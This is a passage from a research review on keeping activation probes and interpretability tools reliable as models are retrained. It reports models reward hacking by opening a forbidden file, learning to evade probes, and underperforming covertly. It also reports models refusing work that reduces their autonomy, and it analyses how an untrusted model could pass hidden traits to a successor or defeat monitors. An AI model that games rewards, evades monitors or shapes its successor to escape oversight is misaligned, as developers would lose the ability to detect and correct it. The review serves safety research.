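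*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) provides the best evidence on planted behaviour, reporting features that causally affect the behaviour in all ten of its model organisms. It also reports no false signal when comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, but this is an easy test because identical copies have no differences to misread. Comparing two versions separated by a large but harmless update would show more about the false alarms a developer should expect.

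A crosscoder can make a concept look new when the old model already had it. Its training can penalise long directions, which may shrink a weak direction from the old model to nothing. Minder and colleagues address such artefacts.

A crosscoder can also miss real changes. It has to reconstruct both activations in full, and most of their content is the same, so a small change has little effect on the training objective. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) therefore proposes that a dictionary trained on the difference h_new − h_old should be better at finding backdoors. Updates can also change behaviour without adding new concepts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that supervised fine-tuning repurposed features that both models share and suppressed some that only the base model had. A search limited to new features would miss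 both kinds of change, just as it would miss the refusal features in Gemma.

In a self-improvement loop, comparing each model with its predecessor also misses inherited behaviour. If model n already tends to sabotage experiments and model n+1 inherits the tendency, it will appear among the features the two models share. Comparing each successor with a trusted ancestor as well would help, but the list of harmless differences would grow with every generation.

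### Readers that answer in sentences

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. To make one, researchers fine-tune a copy of the monitored model with a small adapter. They insert activations at placeholder positions in the copy's prompt, add a question, and train the copy to answer correctly. An auditor can ask the oracle what a model is concealing without first collecting the labelled examples that a probe would require.

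Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have two parts. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. A close match means the description captured much of the activation. The description can still miss something important, because leaving out a small component that matters for safety may add very little to the reconstruction error.

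Both kinds of reader learn one model's coordinates, but training a new one on each successor, the obvious procedure, can make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) reports this result from 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and learned not to say it. Some copies learned to give hints, and others to refuse. Bersia and Gaintseva then used the same procedure to train one oracle on each copy's activations and one on the original model's.

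The clearest results come from the copies that gave hints and had trained on nothing but the game:

| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles that failed to name the word still encoded it in their own activations. A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle's own activations identified which of the five words it was far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the probability the oracle gave to the right word. A plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout the training activations but didn't help answer the training questions.

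The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had labelled examples and only five words to choose from, while the oracle had to generate the word. Bersia and Gaintseva also warn that their probes on the fine-tuned copies may detect the particular copy rather than the word. The differences between oracles were much smaller for copies that had learned to refuse. The experiment uses only one model family and one game.

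Even so, it suggests treating oracles differently from probes. Refitting a probe usually recovers most of the performance it lost in an update. Retraining an oracle may make it miss a trait that the successor always has, such as a persistent concealed aim. A developer could keep the old oracle and ask it and the retrained one the same questions. The old oracle worked well here, but the updates were small adapters, and its performance after distillation or a new stage of post-training is unknown.

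### One probe for several models

A method from August 2026 tries to avoid rebuilding tools at all. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, map the activations of different models into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model m has a linear adapter A_m into the space and another back out. For an activation h, the position in the common space is

z = Φ(A_m N_m(h))

where N_m rescales the model's activations and removes correlations between coordinates, and Φ is a small neural network that all the models share. After scaling z to length 1, a probe computes w·z + b with the same w and b for every model.

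To build the space, Kim and colleagues ran the same texts through four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B). They read the middle layer only where all four tokenisers end a token, so the four models' activations at each point follow exactly the same text. Training rewards mapping each activation to a position that can be decoded back into that activation and into the other models' activations for the same text. It also rewards placing positions for the same text closer together than positions for different texts.

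They then froze everything. To add a model, a developer fits only its two adapters on unlabelled text, so that its positions match the average of the original four and still decode into its own activations. Existing probes don't change. Unlike realignment between two versions of one model, this method never requires fitting a map for a particular pair.

Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties on the four models' pooled data. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each model's activations. On OLMo-2-7B, which they added later, the unchanged probes averaged 0.959. The probe for harmful requests reached 0.970, but the one for biased questions fell to 0.853, from at least 0.956 on the original models. Fitting the new adapters on about 10,000 text positions worked nearly as well as using 100,000.

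These averages make the task look harder than it was. The toxicity probe scored between 0.999 and 1.000, but it only had to tell toxic comments from news articles, which also differ in topic and style. Kim and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, so a developer should expect to set a new threshold for each added model.

Many models can't be included because they fail a preliminary test, which checks whether a simple linear map can match a candidate's activations to Llama's for the same text. Four of the nine candidates passed, with at least 98.6% of texts matched. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, matched under 5%. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split. A developer would learn whether a successor passes only after training it.

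Models related to the original four did better. Kim and colleagues added ten, and all joined the common space successfully, but none was a fine-tuned successor of a connected model. The closest to a new generation was SmolLM3-3B, which comes from a later series than SmolLM2-1.7B. Its texts mostly fell in the right region of the common space for all nine properties, though this is a less strict test than measuring a probe's AUROC.

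The nine properties Kim and colleagues tested all concern the text a model reads, not hidden or hostile behaviour. The method's design also gives some reason to doubt that it would work for detecting sabotage. A new model's adapter learns to match the average of older models on ordinary web pages, instructions, code and mathematics, and that average doesn't include anything that only the new model computes. Training the positions to decode back into the model's own activations should help preserve such information, but the round trip kept only 73% of the variance for OLMo-2-7B and 59% for Qwen3-14B, and a shared probe can't use what the adapter discards.

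The interface can also reuse a natural language autoencoder, by translating another model's activations into the coordinates of the model it was trained on. Kim and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-7B, and had a classifier guess from each description which of the nine properties the original text came from. The classifier was right for 95% of descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations and 85% for OLMo-2-7B's. Nearly all of the drop came from texts about sentiment. The classifier recognised only 6% of these, although a probe in the common space identified them successfully. Like the oracles, the autoencoder seemed to work well overall but failed on one subject.

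### What each method costs per generation

The costs below exclude testing the rebuilt tool, which every method needs. The first row repeats the ordinary refitted probe for comparison.

| Method | Work for each successor | What it assumes about the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | One pass of the labelled examples through the model, then a quick fit | A linear signal exists at the chosen layer, and the old labels still apply |
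| Sparse autoencoder, unchanged | None | Features still fire in the same situations |
| Sparse autoencoder, adapted | Further training, 5 million tokens for Mistral-7B, and a review of the feature names | The information a monitor needs stays concentrated in a few features |
| Crosscoder | New training on text run through both models, and human review of the features | The dangerous change is new and large enough to stand out |
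| Activation oracle | About 18 hours on one A100 graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model | The retrained oracle reports what it reads |
| Natural language autoencoder | New training of both parts, or a map into the old model's coordinates | Descriptions include small components that matter for safety |
| Shared interface | Two adapters, together 12.6 to 25.2 million weights for the main models, fitted on 10,000 to 100,000 unlabelled text positions | The successor is compatible and represents the property as older models do |

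## What happens when a probe's verdict influences the next training round?

In the studies so far, researchers updated a model for reasons unrelated to the probe and then measured how much worse the probe performed. When a developer instead acts on the probe's results, the next round of training favours low probe scores, whether or not the model has stopped misbehaving.

### Three routes into training

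A probe's verdict influences training most directly when the developer adds its score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, or subtracts it from the reward in reinforcement learning. Every training step then pushes the score down.

Developers can also act on individual transcripts. Suppose a probe flags 50 of a research agent's 10,000 transcripts. The developer might delete those 50 and train the successor on the rest, or use the flagged transcripts as examples of what to avoid. The training objective doesn't include the probe's score, but any sabotage the probe missed stays in the training data, where the successor can learn to imitate it.

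The third route is selection. A developer who trains several candidate successors may keep those that pass the probe and discard the others. A team that changes the settings and reruns training whenever a model fails the probe is also selecting models by the probe's results, even if everyone on the team thinks of the probe as a test. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) mentions both retraining on flagged samples and model selection as ways for a deployed monitor to become a training signal.

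### Selection among candidates

In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate successors, 20 tend to sabotage experiments. In 18 of those, the tendency shows up along the probe's direction, and the probe flags all 18. It misses the other two, where the tendency takes a different form, so the detection rate is 90%. The remaining 80 candidates are clean, and at a 1% false-alarm rate about 79 of them pass.

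About 81 candidates pass, and two of them are bad, so selection has cut the chance of a bad successor from 20% to 2.5%. But the probe has already missed both of those bad candidates, and running it again on the chosen model would only repeat the first test. A developer who did this and applied the 90% figure again would conclude that the risk had fallen to about 0.25%, when it would still be 2.5%.

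The risk can build up over generations. Suppose that a clean model always produces candidates in these proportions, that a bad model passes its undetectable form to all its descendants, and that the developer picks at random among the candidates that pass. Each generation then has a 2.5% chance of starting an undetectably bad lineage. The probability that the current model belongs to such a lineage is 22% after ten generations and 50% after 28, even though every model passed the probe. Without the probe, if either form of the tendency were inherited, the probability after ten generations would be 89%. Selecting with the probe is therefore still worthwhile, but its 90% detection rate no longer applies to the resulting models.

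Picking the candidate with the lowest score can be much worse than picking at random among those that pass. If the two undetected candidates score like clean ones, the chance of picking one of them stays at about 2.4%. If their scores average one standard deviation below those of clean candidates, it rises to about 18%, which is nearly as bad as having no probe. A developer who uses a probe for selection should therefore treat its result as pass or fail and ignore how far below the threshold a candidate scores.

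These proportions are invented, and the assumption about inheritance matters most. A fine-tuned successor could plausibly inherit an unusual encoding along with the weights, but a successor trained from scratch is less likely to have it unless it learns the behaviour from its predecessor's data.

Using a probe to select among trained models puts less pressure on it than training against it does. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* illustrates the difference with an analogy. If you ask strangers to translate a phrase into French, the first who can do it probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say the phrase in French, passers-by will look it up. Selection chooses among models that training has already produced, while training against the probe changes which models it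 produces. MacDermott concedes that selection helps little when few of the models are aligned to begin with. If 1% are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Selection also becomes more like training when it is repeated over many generations, because each round starts from the models that passed the last.

### Training against frozen and updated probes

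*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when the probe supplies the only signal for better behaviour. The researchers trained two models to be less harmful: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little tendency to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed that tendency. They also trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest.

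At each step the model answered a set of prompts, and the probe scored every token of the answers. With s_t as the score of token t, and positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest, the loss was

L = average of max(0, 1 + s_t) + β · KL

A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum being averaged, while a token that scores −1 or lower adds nothing. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, and β sets the term's weight. Gradients passed through the probe into the model, so training could lower the loss by changing the model's activations.

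Libon and colleagues compared a frozen probe with one they kept refitting as the model changed. They reused the original labelled completions for each refit, so the updates needed no new labels.

When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, towards the harmless side of the boundary, much like the shift of (−3, 0) in the toy model. The two classes stayed separate, but the probes no longer flagged the harmful answers.

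Continuously updated probes reduced harmful answers much further and kept the model's general abilities close to their original level. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° as the model changed. The honesty experiment's main comparison tested only updated probes. The share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 when the model had to satisfy sixteen linear probes at once.

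Afterwards, linear probes fitted from scratch could still detect both properties. Their AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and for dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. This is good evidence against the idea that training on a probe must hide the property from every later probe. There are three reasons to be careful with it:

- The better harmfulness scores partly reflect worse answers. At most 1% of the answers were explicit refusals, and many were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dish. The honesty training did not have this problem.
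- The main tests of the fresh probes used existing labelled text. They show that the trained model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text when it reads it, which is different from catching the misbehaviour that remains in its own answers.
- The high AUROC for dishonesty comes from lies that models told on instruction. On the benchmark of honesty under pressure, a fresh probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. Training did little damage there, but the probe was weak to begin with.

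### Rewards without a gradient through the probe

A model can lower its average probe score in two ways, and a developer can choose which of them training uses. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y and s(y) the score of that answer. The average score is J = Σ π(y)s(y), and by the product rule its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

∇J = Σ s(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇s(y)

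The first sum makes high-scoring answers less likely. The second lowers the score of an answer without making it rarer. Suppose the model cheats half the time, cheating scores 2 and honest work scores 0, so J = 1. Training can reduce J to 0.2 by cutting the rate of cheating to 10%. It can also reach 0.2 by leaving the rate at 50% and changing the activations so that cheating scores 0.4.

Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through the probe's score to the activations it reads. Training therefore doesn't change those activations specifically to lower the score, but the probe may still degrade because they change as training updates the weights.

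Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested the difference at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying the internals of AI models. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file the model had been told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

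They then subtracted a probe's score from the reward. In one version, the probe read the model being trained, and the score was treated as a fixed number. In another, gradients also flowed through the score. In a third, a separate frozen model read the text, and a probe on that model supplied the score. All three versions nearly eliminated cheating, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which none of the models had seen in training. These models opened the file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 99% for the model with ordinary Countdown training.

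After 150 updates, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 where gradients flowed through the score. In the other versions it was 0.87 to 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every version.

Deleting bad transcripts was less reliable than penalising them. When Fel and colleagues removed the attempts that opened the file, the model stopped cheating in only one of three runs. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of methods against reward hacking, also found that penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did. With less accurate monitors, though, the penalties harmed the model's coding more.

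For harmful answers, Fel and colleagues compared Libon's method with a reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes each answer, and the reward depends on how far the copy's activations lie along the direction from safe to harmful text. Each table cell gives the Mistral result first and the Llama result second.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUROC | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
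|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 98% / 98% |
| Updated probe, gradients through the score | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 98% / 90% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 80% / 86% |

In Libon's result (second row), refitting the probe during training improved the model's behaviour, but the probe from before training still became nearly useless. Its AUROC was 0.52, so it ranked examples barely better than chance, and a new threshold would not have repaired it. Fresh linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

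The frozen copy preserved the old probe but led to more refusals. It also gave up part of the reason for using a probe, because the copy reads only the successor's text and its score can't reflect anything the successor computes but doesn't write down. This limit is acceptable for harmful answers, where the harm is in the text, but the score wouldn't help against sabotage that leaves no trace there.

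The harmfulness results come from one run per setting. Longer training also caused new problems. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original Mistral probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Under the frozen-copy reward, longer training produced repeated refusals and lengthy moralising, which score low on harmfulness but are useless.

### When refitting hides the property

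A refitted linear probe recovered the property in all these language-model experiments, but Fel and colleagues built a toy network in which it did not. They repeatedly found and removed the direction that encoded an unwanted feature, while the task continued to reward the network for using that feature. When they removed the direction every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction that a linear probe could read. When they removed it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe found almost nothing, but the network was still using the feature and a small neural-network probe could recover it almost perfectly.

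A simplified case shows how this is possible. Let u be +1 when a model is cheating and −1 when it isn't, and let c be an unrelated feature that is equally often +1 and −1. Suppose the network stores c and the product uc. On its own, uc gives no information about u, because it is +1 both when the model cheats and c = +1 and when it works honestly and c = −1. No weighted sum of c and uc separates cheating from honest work either. But a later layer that can multiply the two recovers u exactly, since uc · c = u.

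The toy result comes from a single run. The toy task rewarded the network for using the hidden feature, while Libon's training offered no reward for harmful answers. This difference probably matters, because it means Libon's training did little to preserve a hidden route to those answers. In the harmfulness experiments at Goodfire, a nonlinear probe beat a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, and the gap was similar without any training against harm. Reinforcement learning on difficult research tasks could be closer to the toy case, because cheating or sabotaging a test can earn a reward there.

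### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some researchers think developers should never train on signals from a model's internals. Zvi Mowshowitz gave this position its best-known name in his 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* summarises the warning as a claim that optimising against such a tool eventually degrades it. If that happens, the developer can no longer tell whether the training worked, because a low score could mean either that the model has improved or that the tool has stopped working, and trying again won't settle which.

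Neel Nanda replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that training usually takes the path of least resistance. The probe has to withstand a great deal of pressure if evading it is the only way to do well on a task, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe. The toy network gives some support for this worry, but Libon's results do not.

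In Countdown, the model had an easy alternative to cheating. The target was always the lowest number in the stated range, so a model that learned this could earn the full reward without opening the file. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* used harder tasks, medium and hard programming problems on which Qwen3-4B could cheat by overwriting the tests. Penalties from a probe or a language-model judge failed in most runs. Adding easier problems reduced cheating, as expected from Nanda's argument. The two experiments also used different models and probes, so task difficulty may not fully explain the difference in results.

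High accuracy before training did not protect those monitors. The same study simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% by flipping correct labels at random. These simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and because the errors were random, no style of cheating could earn more. A real probe makes systematic mistakes, like those on the two undetected candidates in the selection example, and a model can learn to exploit them. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) gives an extreme example from a student project on very small models. The probe identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when it was added to the reward.

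According to Libon and colleagues, earlier work by Cundy and Gleave (2025) and by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that training with such detectors can produce either better behaviour or evasion, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and how strongly training kept the model close to its original state. Gupta and Jenner likewise found that reinforcement learning can teach models to evade some kinds of probe but not others.

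Researchers disagree about whether removing the gradient is enough to protect the probe's representation. In the programming study, ordinary reward penalties were enough to shift activations in ways that lowered the probe's score, which the paper presents as contrary to Taufeeque's results. On Countdown, the original probe lost some accuracy under such penalties but remained useful. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an earlier project on reducing false statements, also reports that a probe still worked as a monitor after being used as a reward. In the programming study, a probe trained on examples of the actual loophole stopped the cheating, but its scores still shifted in runs with new random seeds, so developers who judge success by behaviour alone could miss this.

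For harmful requests, the evidence so far favours Nanda's side, provided the developer refits the probe afterwards. Sabotage is harder because refitting needs labelled examples from the successor, and realistic ones are scarce. If training degrades a sabotage probe, the developer may have no good way to rebuild it, or even to detect the problem. The experiments were also small. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested its technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, still describes the possible loss of monitorability as a hurdle to overcome.

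### Keeping one probe in reserve

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measurable proxies for alignment are better kept out of training, because what a developer leaves out determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards. For probes, this means keeping at least one out of the loss, the reward, the data filter and the choice between candidates, even when the developer trains on others. If scores improve on the probes used in training but not on the reserved one, the developer has a reason to suspect evasion.

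To keep a probe in reserve, the developer has to hold back a set of labelled examples and fit a new probe to each successor, because ordinary drift may make a stored weight vector stale. These examples should differ in kind from those used to fit the training probes, since two probes trained on lies the model was told to tell could both be detecting the instruction rather than the lying.

A probe isn't independent of another just because it reads a different layer. In the harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues trained against a probe at layer 19, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. A developer could test how much two probes have in common by training a model organism against one of them. If the behaviour persists and both probes stop detecting it, the second is a poor backup for the first.

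A reserve probe also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if its score never enters the loss. Suppose it flags a model, and the team changes the training data, retrains and retests until a version passes. If every new version is still bad and has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. The team has then selected a model whose problem the reserve probe misses, as could happen with any other probe.

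Information can leak in less obvious ways. Engineers may read the transcripts that the reserve flags and rewrite the training data to avoid similar ones. If an AI system does part of that work, it may see the results while helping to build the successor, and an untrusted system could use them deliberately.

The reserve is useful only if its results affect decisions, so the developer can't prevent it from losing validity. They can slow that loss by using the reserve only on final candidates, telling the training team whether a model passed but not which examples it failed, and counting every test. After an alarm, the developer should investigate the cause before anyone trains another version. Once a fixed number of alarms have led to changes, the developer can release the old reserve for use in training and build a replacement from new examples. New examples of harmful requests are easy to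 get, but for sabotage, the supply of good labelled examples limits how many times the developer can replace the reserve.

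## Could an untrusted model shape its successor to defeat the probes?

Developers who repeatedly select models by a probe's results can end up with one that the probe misses, even though nobody intended it. An untrusted model that helps to train its successor might aim for that outcome. It would try to produce a successor that could, for example, sabotage research without raising the probe's score. Five conditions have to hold for this to work:

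1. The predecessor influences something that determines the successor's internals, such as its training data.
2. The predecessor can foresee how this influence changes what the probe reads.
3. The change survives later training and a refit of the probe.
4. The successor passes the developer's validation.
5. The predecessor has a reason to help a successor whose aims it can't be sure of.

If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the plan would work about 3% of the time. But a self-improvement loop gives the model a new opportunity in every generation, and ten independent attempts would have a 27% chance of at least one success. These figures are invented, and they illustrate only that a plan's reliance on several doubtful steps is less reassuring when the model can try repeatedly.

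Three experiments bear on parts of the argument. In *RSI Control*, Zhou and Sehwag (2026) of Scale AI told frontier models to plant a hidden property in a small successor. The models succeeded in 36% of 374 runs, most often when they controlled the training data. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can learn to hide concepts from probes they weren't trained against, although nonlinear probes and combinations of probes at several layers were harder to evade. Shire and Kim found that a party controlling an update could lower detection in one of three targeted harm categories without setting off two checks that need no new labels.

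None of these experiments shows a model shaping a frontier successor's internals without being prompted to. Researchers chose the goal in all three, and none of the properties planted in the Scale AI runs was aimed at activation probes.

### Influence through data that looks harmless

Influence over the successor is the easiest condition to meet, because models already write training examples and training code, and grade answers. Writing the examples gives a model more control than grading does, since reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the successor already shows.

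Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows how this influence can persist even if a developer filters the data for suspicious content. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a student on the numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

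A simplified version of their theory explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ to its weights. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student trains to close the gap. One gradient step of size η on half the squared error changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

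δ·(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its derivatives differ from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

Earlier evidence suggested that subliminal learning required this shared start. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this by pairing teachers and students from the small Pythia and OLMo families. Each teacher favoured one animal and wrote numbers for the student to train on. The table shows how often a student favoured its teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much those students exceeded their matched controls.

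| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

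Traits transfer much more strongly when the teacher and student start from the same model, but a shared start isn't necessary. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of from sampled numbers, pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. A successor from a new pretraining run could therefore still pick up traits from its predecessor's data. But the effect may be weaker in practice, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

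The effect also varies between models, and nobody has explained why. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no effect in Ministral and a substantially larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma.

### What an inherited trait does to a probe

Most of this research measures what the student says. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured its activations, which are what a probe reads. They compared two average differences:

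v_teacher = average of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(x) − h_original(x)]

Blank and colleagues compared two directions in activation space. The first is the direction the trait instruction moves the teacher's activations. The second, v_student, is the direction fine-tuning moves the student's activations, measured with a neutral instruction before and after fine-tuning. The two directions became steadily more aligned during training, but in students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity between the two stayed at about 0.1. When the researchers replaced the student's activations along v_student with the original model's, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

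If fine-tuning only added the same vector to every activation, it would shift every probe score by the same amount, and a new threshold would repair the probe. Hiding sabotage without changing other scores would require a change that depends on what the model is doing, and the experiments on subliminal learning do not demonstrate such a change.

A developer who had found the direction of a bad trait in the predecessor could even use this alignment to check the successor, by looking for movement along that direction. But Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such alignment only when they had created the teacher's trait by adding a vector to its activations. When the teacher's preference came from a written instruction, students acquired the preference without the matching direction. The two studies used different models and also measured alignment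 differently. Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the tokens of the student's answers and took their reference direction from questions about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues read activations at the point where the answer begins and took their direction from the instruction. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

An aim such as "sabotage safety research, but only when nobody will check" may also be too conditional for one constant vector to capture. Blank and colleagues found that a preference for an animal did not pass to the student if that animal's vector had no effect on the original model. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors, which are conditional by design, transferred. None of these experiments tested whether data can pass on a way of concealing a trait from probes as well as the trait itself.

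Results from small experiments may not carry over to a developer's main training run either. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of animal preferences when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when training all the weights, but in a model of only 160 million parameters.

### Foreseeing the effect

A model can pass on a trait unintentionally, but to defeat a probe on purpose, it would have to predict how its data will change the successor's activations, at a layer and in a direction that the developer may not have chosen yet.

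Research on subliminal learning suggests that an untrusted model would find it hard to shape its successor in this way. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits often increase more in the student than the teacher's own trait does, so a predecessor that tried to pass on one preference might strengthen another. A stronger preference in the teacher also doesn't always produce a stronger one in the student. When Tang and colleagues rewrote the teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference became stronger but the student's became weaker.

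Reading the data would not help the predecessor much. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that accidental structure in the weights carries much of the trait, rather than a meaningful link between animals and numbers.

Developers also struggle to predict how a probe will perform on a successor, even with much better access than the predecessor has, because no general measure of how much a model has changed is a reliable guide. The predecessor has no obvious advantage over them unless it can see how successors score on the probes and adjust its work in response. It could then shape a successor without having to predict the effect of each change, so developers have good reason to keep probe scores from it.

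### Surviving training and validation

McGuinness and colleagues cite earlier research on sleeper agents in which planted behaviour, activated by a trigger, persisted through safety training. Subliminal traits seem more fragile. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that in two studies the traits disappeared when the student's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. Several more stages of training will expose a successor to many such differences.

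Refitting the probes to the successor makes evasion harder still, because the predecessor would need a change that also defeats probes nobody has fitted yet. Refitting doesn't rule evasion out, since the models in *Neural Chameleons* evaded probes fitted to their final weights, but those models had been trained specifically to evade probes.

The successor then has to pass validation. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an auditor that had the student and several trait-free students for comparison, but neither the teacher nor any description of the trait. The auditor reliably found traits tied to a particular word, because training had raised that word's probability more than any other's. It could not detect, identify or block a behaviour carried in the body of the network. Sabotage is much more like such a behaviour than a trait tied to one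 word, so a clean result from a general audit would be weak evidence against sabotage.

A hidden change is harder to get past tests that use the right labelled examples. In Shire and Kim's study, a canary test caught the hostile updates that had escaped two other checks, but the researchers devised that test afterwards and no attacker had tried to beat it.

### Why would a model help its successor?

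The remaining condition, a motive, has the least evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models for sabotage. The researchers placed four models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Some tasks involved changing or monitoring a model with the same name as the one doing the work. A language model flagged some actions as attempted sabotage, but every case that the researchers reviewed by hand was a false alarm.

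Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview often refused, particularly when the research would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. So some models do react when the work involves modifying them. But they refused openly, and a developer can deal with that far more easily than with covert sabotage.

Souly and colleagues point out that their test could have missed a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught. Depending on the setting, the Opus preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 13% to 17% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27% to 36%. A later paper on monitoring, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), still says that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, but that some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

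For a model that calculates its interests, the motive depends on how likely the successor is to share its aims. Let p be that probability, B the benefit to the predecessor if a like-minded successor escapes monitoring, H the harm to its interests if a successor with rival aims does, and C the expected cost of getting caught. Helping pays only if

pB > (1 − p)H + C

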